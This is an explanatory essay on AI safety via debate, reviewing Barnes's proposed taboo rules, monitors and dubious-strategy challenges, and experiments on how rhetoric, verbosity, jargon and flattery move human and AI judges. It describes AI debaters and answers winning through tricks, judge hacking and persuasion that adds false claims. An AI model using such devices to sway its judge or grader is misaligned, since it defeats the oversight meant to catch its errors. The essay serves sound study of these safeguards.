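# Taboo rules, monitors and dubious-strategy challenges in AI debate

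## Debate between AI systems and the three proposed safeguards

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their trainers cannot check unaided. Two systems argue before a judge, who usually knows less about the subject than they do, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward used to train them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that two well-matched opponents would expose each other's errors, helping the judge recognize a right answer that he or she could not have found alone.

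In most training from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and training moves the system towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. When they can't, training rewards looking correct. Debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing mistakes, which might help people tell the difference. But a debater can also win with a trick, meaning a way of arguing that sways the judge whether or not the claim is true, and training that rewards winning will reward tricks too.

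### How the game works

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, and decided that this made matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, and two systems with a shared interest could settle on lies that agree with each other.

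The two debaters can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as programs for the board game Go have done. Human judging is slow and expensive, so another model can learn to imitate the judge and supply most of the rewards. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have had to defend.

The standard example is a debate about where the judge should go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has nothing to add, Bali wins. A complete case for either place would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch of it, leaving out topics such as beaches and prices.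 The judge can still learn something about the whole tree from that branch, because a strong opponent with a better objection to Bali would have used it.

Each debater in this game chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Researchers testing the game often assign sides instead. The honest debater defends the better answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one by any means the rules allow.

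### Why honesty is supposed to win

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained to win does best by telling the truth.

They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. By itself, H can settle only easy questions. If one debater may supply evidence x, H can settle any question q that has a short checkable proof, because the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) output true. If an opponent may then pick the most damaging reply y, the answer is yes only when some x survives every possible y, written ∃x∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When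 the number of turns may grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below a huge number and how many lie below half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part he says is false, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge, H, can then settle the original count by doing some addition and checking whether that one number is prime, which is easy.

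The theorem behind this lets its user choose a judge who suits the problem and never errs on the last small step, but human judges can't be tailored to each problem and can make mistakes. The central claim is therefore partly about people, and Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They worried that judges would believe what they wanted to believe, and that a debater might slip a hidden flaw past someone checking statements full of unfamiliar words. The theorem also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters lack it, which leaves room for obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

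The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" could not settle whether a dishonest debater can manipulate its judge. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9% in debate. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels, but it could not lie about them or use language to flatter or alarm the judge.

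Irving and Askell (*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, 2019) described debate as an amplifier that may improve the answers of a biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias, but may worsen those of a judge who welcomes agreeable falsehoods. They suspected that debate fails below some threshold of judging ability, but called this only an intuition. Later results give some support to both effects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that rhetorical devices moved human verdicts towards the side that used them.

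### The worry put to Barnes, and her reply

Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, had tested debate with people in the debaters' roles. Players who knew physics argued about physics problems before judges who knew little physics and were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In April 2021 Daniel Filan published an interview with her on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research. He asked whether, if training worked and produced systems extremely good at convincing people, those systems might find arguments that humans wrongly find convincing. Filan compared this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once someone optimises for it. In debate, the measure is whether the judge is convinced, which stands in for whether the argument is valid.

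Barnes agreed that this was definitely a problem. She did not think we could infer much about its size from the dismal state of political debate, since people have hardly tried to design human debates for truthfulness, and AI debaters allow techniques that human debaters do not. Her group had worked out two devices in some detail. In the first, when each debater accuses the other of a mistake, either can give up a small part of its score to choose which part of the argument comes next. An honest debater that knows where the error is regains those points on reaching it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points and finds nothing. The second, cross-examination, lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what happened afterwards, so it cannot reinterpret an ambiguous phrase to suit the later debate.

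These devices deal with evasion and ambiguity. Barnes wrote only a few sentences about persuasive tricks themselves, in which she suggested three safeguards. Debaters could argue over whether a claim used "a dubious persuasive strategy", monitors separate from the judges could watch for anything suspicious, and rules could taboo certain styles or types of argument, such as anything that gets political. She also suggested mild optimisation, which means stopping short of the most persuasive argument that training could find.

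When Filan asked whether she thought the problem could be dealt with, she said many of the difficulties that first occur to people were relatively fixable, but added, "I'm still not confident that it's all fine overall". She also did not expect strong assurance that any set of rules was good enough for powerful systems. By the time of the interview she had stopped working on debate, and she mostly doubted that anyone would use it to train real systems. She valued it because people could act it out and so discover problems that related training methods would share.

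The three safeguards were suggested in conversation and never specified as a protocol. Barnes did not say who would write the taboo rules, whether the monitors would be people or models, what would happen to an argument after a monitor objected to it, or how a debater would be penalized for a proven trick.

### What each safeguard requires

A taboo rule forbids a topic, a style or a pattern of argument in advance. A monitor is a reader other than the judge who looks for tricks and marks suspicious passages (a flag), but does not decide the debate. A dubious-strategy challenge is a debater's claim that its opponent used a trick, and that claim then becomes the question under debate. On the most natural reading of Barnes's remarks, they divide the work like this:

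| Safeguard | When it acts | Who acts | What that party must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo rule | Before the argument | The rule-maker | Which kinds of argument mislead judges, in debates that have not happened yet |
| Monitor | During the argument, ahead of the verdict | An outside reader | What a trick looks like, though not the answer to the question |
| Dubious-strategy challenge | After the argument | The opponent | That this passage is a trick, and how to convince the judge of it |

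The dubious-strategy challenge has the longest history of the three safeguards. Irving and colleagues considered a debater that tries to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They proposed keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take many of them, and noted that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. They also suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other side exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

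### An appeal to fear, handled three ways

In an invented example, two AI systems debate whether a town's footbridge design is safe, which it is. The honest debater says the main beams can carry two and a half times the weight of the heaviest crowd that would fit on the deck, and offers a calculation that can be inspected. The dishonest debater says the bridge is unsafe but does not mention the beams. Instead, it asks the judge to picture the deck giving way one morning under a class of seven-year-olds, and then the parents wanting to know who approved it.

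The honest debater has little to rebut here, because a collapse would be terrible and the passage contains no claim about loads or steel that could be shown to be false. But the passage makes a judge who is not an engineer more likely to choose the answer that feels cautious.

If the rules already forbid vivid descriptions of imagined deaths, whoever enforces them can strike the passage or penalise the debater without knowing anything about bridges. This works only if the rule-maker foresaw the move. The dishonest debater could leave out the children and say that no responsible council gambles with lives, which puts much the same pressure on the judge in blander words. And if the beams really had been too weak, the same rule would have hindered an honest debater trying to tell the judge how many people might die.

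A monitor can object without any such rule. She flags the passage because it raises alarm but contains nothing about this design. Her flag might warn the judge or keep the passage from the judge altogether. Later in the interview, Barnes mentioned checks that stop suspicious persuasion from being passed on, which sounds more like the second. Either way, the monitor is judging how the argument is made. She does not know whether the bridge is sound, so she cannot be sure that the alarm is misplaced.

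The honest debater, who does know, can challenge the passage as a trick, on the grounds that it would read the same about any other bridge and so cannot be evidence about this design. The dishonest debater may answer that how bad a collapse would be affects how large a safety margin the town should demand. That is true, and the judge now has to decide whether the passage was an argument for a larger margin or merely frightened its reader. This takes less engineering knowledge than the original question, but the passage has just frightened the judge who must decide it. Upholding the challenge also would not prove the bridge safe, since a debater can use a trick to support a true answer.

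Barnes described a cruder appeal to fear, in which a debater abandons the subject and threatens the judge with horrible suffering for picking the other side. She conceded that her group's work had assumed judges who follow their instructions, and that everything else fails if a debater can persuade them not to. A taboo or a monitor might stop such a threat before the judge reads it. A challenge comes after the judge has read the threat, and works only if the judge is still willing to apply the rules.

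### Tests so far

No published experiment seems to have tested the three safeguards together, but the search covered only preprints from 2025 and 2026 and could have missed an earlier one. An overlooked test is somewhat less likely because Carro and colleagues' review of past experiments lists none with banned rhetoric, monitors or challenges. The review does list debates in which the judge cannot see a source text, the debaters choose their own side, more than two agents take part or the question is subjective, as well as several attempts at training debaters. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists and scoring rubrics for judges but did not test them or any of Barnes's three ideas.

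A word limit is the closest thing to a tested ban. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors, unless something restrains the players. When they capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess, the game stayed balanced. A computer can enforce this limit by counting words, but it can't enforce a rule against frightening the judge that way. The limit also kept critics from making some points fully or clearly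 when more detail might have helped the judge.

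## How far rhetoric moves a judge's verdict

The three safeguards are worth their drawbacks only if rhetoric changes a fair number of verdicts. In the most direct measurement, Liu and colleagues at Brown University compared versions of the same debates with and without a rhetorical device on one side. On average, a device moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it. Larger experiments on political persuasion suggest that the most effective method may be to make many factual claims, which doesn't look like a trick.

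### Detective stories with known culprits

Liu and colleagues staged debates about four short mysteries with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers on a puzzle website had found most suspicious. The human judges read only the debate. Each debater spoke three times, first setting out facts that favoured its side, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other's. Both had to keep to facts from the story.

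In one story, Fiona Duncan takes a diamond necklace from a bed during a cocktail party. One debater accuses her, because her pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, because his suit has pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

One side of a debate then used one of four devices. The table shows how far each device moved the verdicts, and how many judges could afterwards identify the device and the side that used it.

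| Device | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in points (95% interval) | Judges who identified the side | Judges who identified the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact and measured everything else against it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | Used bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24% | 8% |
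| Jargon | Put ordinary facts into legal or forensic language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 28% | 8% |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with its own supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 35% | 21% |

The culprit's accuser used each device in some debates and the innocent person's accuser used it in others, with two versions for each side. With one plain debate per story, this made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the right side. They excluded 31 people who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. That left 369 people, of whom 72 had read a plain debate and 297 had read one with a device.

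The overall effect was estimated with the model logit P(first speaker wins) = α + βX, where X is 1 when the first speaker uses the device, −1 when the second speaker does and 0 when neither does. In the raw data, the first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when using the device and 49.7% when the opponent used it. Half of that 17.2-point difference, 8.6 points, is the average gain from using the device. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the true effect could be minor or could change about one verdict in seven.

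The model may be wrong to assume that a device helps both speakers about equally. In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than with a device. On these figures, devices helped second speakers a great deal but not first speakers. But with only 72 judges, the plain-debate figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the difference may be due to chance.

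The study can't rank the four devices. About 75 people judged each one, too few for any single device's effect to reach statistical significance, and a test for differences among the four found no evidence of any. Verbosity also differs from the other three because the debater using it gave the judge more evidence as well as more words, so a judge it swayed may have been responding to a relevant second reason rather than being tricked.

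Several other features of the experiment affect how far the 8.6 points can be generalised:

- **Liu and colleagues selected debates that worked on AI judges.** Six AI models judged every debate in advance. A debate with a device stayed in the study only if at least one model moved towards the side using it and none moved away, and otherwise the researchers generated a new version. An arbitrary piece of jargon would probably do less. A debater in training would also keep whatever wins, though, and could make many more attempts against the judge it actually faces.
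- **The debaters used the devices on instruction.** The experiment measures what happens when a debater uses them, and gives no idea how often a trained debater would discover them.
- **The opponent never answered the device.** Liu and colleagues rewrote only the turns of the side using it and kept the opponent's turns word for word. A live opponent might have pointed out that the jargon added nothing, or that the other side had distorted its claim. This is the very reply on which a dubious-strategy challenge relies, so the result is closer to a measure of an unchallenged trick.
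- **The judges had little idea who was guilty.** They were right between 51% and 52% of the time, with or without devices, when a coin toss would have given 50%. Undecided people are easier to move. If β stayed the same but the judges would otherwise have picked one side 90% of the time, a device would shift the verdicts by only about 3 points.

### Judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias, meaning features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. About 55% of those who had read a debate with a device reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Among judges of debates with a device, only 30% identified the side using it and 11% identified the device itself.

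Judges who correctly identified the side with the rhetorical device voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They answered the questions after giving their verdict, so the verdict could have influenced their answers, and the gap doesn't establish that noticing a device helps people resist it. If no judge could detect the devices and each simply called the side they voted against biased, everyone who correctly named the side with the device would have voted against it. A mild tendency of this kind could produce the whole 15-point gap. Careful readers might also be better at both spotting devices and ignoring them, without one causing the other. To find out whether noticing helps, an experimenter would have to warn a random half of the judges and compare their verdicts with the rest.

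Judges who identified the side were also no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the other judges. This makes sense because half of the devices helped the debater who was telling the truth, so a judge who marks down an argument for its jargon will sometimes mark down the correct one.

Liu and colleagues found no type of judge who was reliably better at resisting rhetorical devices. Familiarity with the device made no difference, and experience of judging debates gave no consistent protection. More confident judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow the device. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, but most of them were judging the two stories that judges found easiest. These judges still sided with the debater using a device in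 69% of cases. In one debate, the debater arguing that Colonel Barrow was guilty, when he was innocent, used verbosity, and a judge found that case more persuasive because of the colonel's large pockets.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter about as much as the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the innocent person's accuser did, a difference of 21.5 points, compared with 17 points from moving a device to the other side. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%.

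However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Any difference between the two orders could therefore be due to one pair of stories being harder.

Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. On the puzzle website, where readers had the full text, each pair contained one story that most people solved and one that divided them. The preference for the first speaker also appears in three of the four stories, where that speaker won between 66% and 72% of verdicts, while verdicts on the fourth split almost evenly. Four stories are a very small sample, and a better test would swap the speakers' order within each story.

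Trainers can easily correct for an order effect by running the same debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts. They can't cancel a rhetorical device's effect this way, because the debater decides whether to use it.

### The number of factual claims

Experiments on political persuasion have had far more participants, so they can compare methods more precisely, but they have no opposing debater and usually no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after.

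The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. It moved people by 8.3 points relative to a control group when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience, also did worse. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

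Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in these conversations. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested.

Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the larger GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

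The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. False claims look more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model runs out of good ones. If so, a debater could learn to mislead without any strategy of lying, because training would reward it for adding claims and some of them would be false.

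One part of the study resembles debate training more closely. A second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the listener most, and the system sent that reply. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The fall in accuracy is small, but it happened without any instruction to be less accurate. In a debate, an opponent could attack the false claims, which might give debaters an incentive to be accurate instead.

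A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The 56 competitive debaters in the study, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching against the AI, they did about one point better, a gain that could be due to chance.

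The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from roughly 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This partly supports a word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues used. But the limits removed only about 4 points of the AI's roughly 14-point persuasive effect. The experiment also changed length and speed together, and speed would matter less to a judge reading a finished transcript.

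People were very poor at recognising false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether the listener felt the other side had lied (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. An honest debater could expose some of the false claims, but refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. An honest debater facing 37 claims under a word limit would have to leave many unanswered.

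Some of this persuasion may be legitimate. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly a trick, and the data can't show which reasons apply. Five to ten months later, the shift in attitudes the AI produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading doesn't help a debate, because the judge decides straight after reading.

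### AI models as judges

A trick that works on the model standing in for the human judge would earn rewards in training even if every human reader saw through it.

Mathematics is a clean test because persuasive language shouldn't affect whether a solution is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI models, which marked deliberately flawed solutions out of five, with and without added persuasion. The paper gives the most detailed results for four of the models. Each technique, of seven in total, was tried with these four on six sets of problems, making 24 combinations of model and problem set. Telling the judge that it had previously approved similar reasoning raised the score in 22 of the 24. Mentioning the effort behind the solution and expressing trust that the judge would reward it raised the score in 23. A plea for sympathy raised it in only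 7 and sometimes lowered it.

These effects were small. The appeal to past judgments raised scores by an average of 3.55%, or about an eighth of a mark on a score of 3.5, counting only the combinations in which the score went up. The largest rise was about 8%. But larger models were not much more resistant, combining techniques increased the effect, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion removed only part of it. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

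More recent work suggests that the judging procedure matters too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment that made one candidate answer more assertive. Under ordinary judging, this raised the probability of a verdict for that answer by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. Under a structured, step-by-step procedure, the rise was 8 to 14 points, apparently because the judges credited the confident tone under headings such as fluency and authority. Another procedure, PBP, kept the rise to 2 points or less. For AI judges, at least, a scoring rubric like those Liu and colleagues suggest can increase the effect of a rhetorical trick if one of its headings rewards that trick.

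Emotional appeals have less predictable effects. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models act as jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. An emotional statement from the defendant could backfire, because the simulated jurors sometimes took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. But *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) gives an example in which two emotional arguments for a wrong answer persuaded a model that had also read three plain arguments for the right one. A single example can't show how common this is, but it does suggest that a debater would learn different emotional tactics from different judges.

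AI judges may have different weaknesses from human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares human preferences with those of reward models, which score answers during training. The two differed most over vague answers and answers full of jargon, which the reward models favored more than people did. Language models used as evaluators differed from people most over length and vagueness. A debater trained against such a judge could learn to be vague even though people would mark it down for vagueness.

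An AI judge can have these weaknesses and still be more accurate than people overall. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with human personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But average accuracy on ordinary debates is weak evidence of how a judge will do against an opponent that has spent its training looking for the judge's errors.

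Liu and colleagues had planned to compare their human and AI judges on the same debates, but left the comparison out. Their records do include a case in which wording alone changed the verdicts of five of the six AI models. In a plain debate about a stolen trophy, five models identified the culprit. In another version with the same facts, the side accusing an innocent person used jargon, and all six models chose that person. Because the researchers kept only debates that moved at least one model, this case can't show how often jargon works.

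## Banning kinds of rhetoric

In the stolen trophy case, jargon persuaded five AI models to reject the correct suspect, though it added no facts to the debate. A rule against jargon would not have hurt the honest side there, and enforcing it would not have required knowing who stole the trophy. But someone has to write a taboo rule before the debate, and wording that covers a trick usually covers some fair arguments too.

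### The parts of a rule

Barnes's suggestion to Filan left open whether a rule should forbid a topic, a style or a pattern of argument. "Anything getting kind of political" could mean a subject such as immigration or a way of talking about any subject, and she added "any particular types of rhetoric you think are harmful". A program can often recognise a topic from its vocabulary, but banning a topic removes honest arguments along with dishonest ones. Style is harder to recognise than topic but easier to separate from content. Banning a pattern, such as citing an expert without giving evidence, most directly targets what is wrong with a bad argument, but enforcing the ban takes the most understanding.

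Someone must then decide which passages break the rule. A list of forbidden words is easy to apply and predictable, but a debater can avoid the words. The judge could decide, but only after reading the passage. A separate model could screen each statement before the judge reads it. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that could be adapted to this job. It finds fallacies in political debates and sorts them into six kinds, including personal attacks, appeals to emotion and appeals to authority. Its training data come from 44 televised debates between American presidential candidates, in which annotators marked 2,744 fallacious passages.

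The classifier's F1 score is 0.74. F1 combines the share of marked passages that are fallacies with the share of fallacies that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. If both shares were 0.74, about a quarter of the passages it marked would not be fallacies, and it would miss about a quarter of the fallacies. The classifier is small by current standards, and a newer model would probably do better. But any model trained this way learns from people's decisions about what counts as a fallacy, so it will repeat some of their mistakes.

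The rule must also specify what happens when a debater breaks it. If the enforcer strikes the offending passage, the judge never sees it, but the rest of the argument may stop making sense. If the enforcer leaves the passage in view and takes points from the debater, the judge can follow the debate but may still be swayed. This penalty deters a debater only if the points it loses are worth more than the verdicts it gains by breaking the rule. The enforcer could also rewrite the passage in neutral language, but this works only if the rewrite keeps the evidence.

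### Three draft rules

The following rules and passages are invented. Each rule is a plausible first draft, and each forbids something fair while permitting something unfair.

Suppose a rule forbids debaters from mentioning any political party, politician or movement. Two debaters disagree about why a county stopped testing its well water. The honest one says, "The governing party cut the testing budget in March, and the laboratory's contract lapsed in April." This is the correct answer, but the rule forbids it because it mentions a party. The dishonest one says, "You'll mostly hear that explanation from people who moved here from the city and want to change how we live." The rule permits this because it names no party, even though it invites the judge to decide by group loyalty.

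A better rule would forbid using anyone's political allegiance as a reason to accept or reject an answer. The honest debater could then mention the budget vote. The remark about newcomers would probably still be forbidden, but only if the enforcer recognised it as political, which someone from another country might not. The new wording could also block fair arguments. For example, if a party's campaign office paid for a study, that is a fair reason to examine the study more carefully.

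A rule that debaters may not describe death or injury vividly could forbid accurate warnings and allow misleading claims. Suppose a family wants to know whether to leave a boiler on overnight, and the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. The rule might well forbid the accurate warning "The gas has no smell, and the children may not wake up." In another debate, about a boiler that is safe, the dishonest debater says, "In the past five years, more than a thousand people have died in homes with this model." The rule allows this statement because it is not vivid. The statement is true, but if 50,000 homes have the boiler, ordinary illness and old age could easily account for that many deaths at home.

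Goffredo and colleagues define an appeal to emotion as an "unessential loading of emotional language". Because of the word "unessential", a ban based on this definition would allow the warning about the leak, but the enforcer would have to know whether the boiler leaks to apply it. The ban would not cover the death count, which contains no emotional language.

*A debater may not cite an expert or institution without giving the evidence behind its view.* Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is edible. "The regional poisons centre examined it and says it is a death cap" breaks this rule, although most people would be wise to trust the centre. "Hartmann's survey of 212 meals found no poisonings" obeys the rule even if Hartmann surveyed a different mushroom. Requiring a source does not prevent misleading evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave both debaters web pages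 to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side. Both could meet a citation requirement, and the judges had no access to the sources.

In all three cases, the obvious repair puts a word such as "reason", "unessential" or "relevant" in place of a feature that a program could detect. The repaired rule is fairer, but enforcing it requires some of the subject knowledge that a taboo rule was meant to make unnecessary.

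### Which devices deserve a ban

Any wording of a ban will forbid something fair, so rule-makers need a way to decide which devices do enough harm to justify one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, drew a useful distinction in his 2017 Slate Star Codex blog post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, at least in ideal conditions, it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. The LessWrong forum's entry *Asymmetric Weapons* defines a symmetric weapon as one that either side can use equally effectively. Alexander classed violence and rhetoric as symmetric.

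In AI debate, the test is whether a rhetorical device helps a false answer as much as a true one. A device that does can still cause harm when it is available to both debaters, because the effects often don't cancel out. The debater with weaker evidence gives up less by using it.

Suppose each debater can make four statements. Each statement of evidence moves the judge by 0.8 units if it comes from the honest debater, but by only 0.3 units if it comes from the dishonest debater, whose evidence is worse. A frightening statement moves the judge by 0.5 units whoever makes it. If the rules allow only evidence, the honest debater leads by 3.2 to 1.2. If they also allow fear, the honest debater still does best with evidence, but the dishonest one switches to fear and the lead shrinks to 3.2 against 2.0. If the honest debater's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the lead, allowing fear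 lowers it from 88% to 77%. If fear moved the judge by 1.0 units, both debaters would use only fear and each would have a 50% chance of winning.

These numbers are made up, but they show why a symmetric device threatens the basis of debate. Barnes told Filan that debate first interested her because it seemed close to the best we could hope for. She said that if people don't even slightly favor the truth when two agents are evenly matched, we are in trouble whatever method we use. But that slight preference can't affect the verdict if the debaters have stopped presenting evidence.

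A ban may achieve little when a debater can switch to another trick. By the same calculation, if the rules forbid appeals to fear but the dishonest debater finds an unlisted device worth 0.45 units, the honest debater's chance rises only from 77% to 80%. Barnes hoped for "slightly more principled arguments" that a debate's rules exclude whole classes of strategies. Banning a whole class would help with this problem, but it would usually forbid more of the fair arguments than banning one device.

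An experimenter could test for symmetry by staging each debate three times, once without the device, once with the honest side using it and once with the dishonest side using it. Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment did this, but it had too few judges to show whether a device helped one side more. Judges were about as accurate with devices as without them, as we would expect if devices were symmetric, but their accuracy was close to chance in both cases.

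Without such tests, we can only make reasonable guesses about the three draft rules. Appeals to political allegiance seem to help honest and dishonest debaters equally, since the judge's loyalties usually have nothing to do with which answer is true. Appeals to fear are less clear. An honest debater describing a real danger has more specific things to say, but a judge who knows nothing about boilers may not notice the difference. Citing experts probably favors the truth if experts are usually right and debaters can't invent or misquote them. A rule against false citations would then do more good than a rule against citing authority.

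### What a ban on political subjects would give up

A ban on political topics is the broadest kind of taboo, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives some idea of its drawbacks. The researchers collected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

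The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, of whom 34 had mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge called a claim true or false, read three rounds of argument and then decided again. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o took opposite sides and the judge could question them. In the comparison format, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was correct about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

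| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper emphasises a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, but that figure compares debate with consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one answer, and about half of the gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. These judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debates. For sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that debate's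 advantage depends on what judges already believe.

The comparison with consultancy also favors debate because the consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then invited back only the 51 of the 68 judges who had engaged most thoughtfully. The 7-point gain doesn't depend on this comparison, although people might improve a little just by reconsidering a claim. The version presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds climate change as a second subject. Its abstract reports that human judges did 4 to 10 points better with debate than with consultancy across the two.

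A ban on political topics could have ruled out all these debates, though few of the claims are political in themselves. One concerns how long droplets from talking stay in the air, which became political only because views on the pandemic came to follow party lines. Someone drafting a list of political topics in 2018 would have had no reason to include masks.

A ban on emotional rhetoric would have affected these debates much less. The debaters were told to use persuasive rhetoric and told that winning, rather than absolute honesty, was the main objective. Two AI models that checked the transcripts for persuasive strategies agreed that debaters had used conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims, while stories and attempts to build rapport or encourage empathy were rare. But these debaters had not been trained to win, and such training might have taught them that emotional appeals work.

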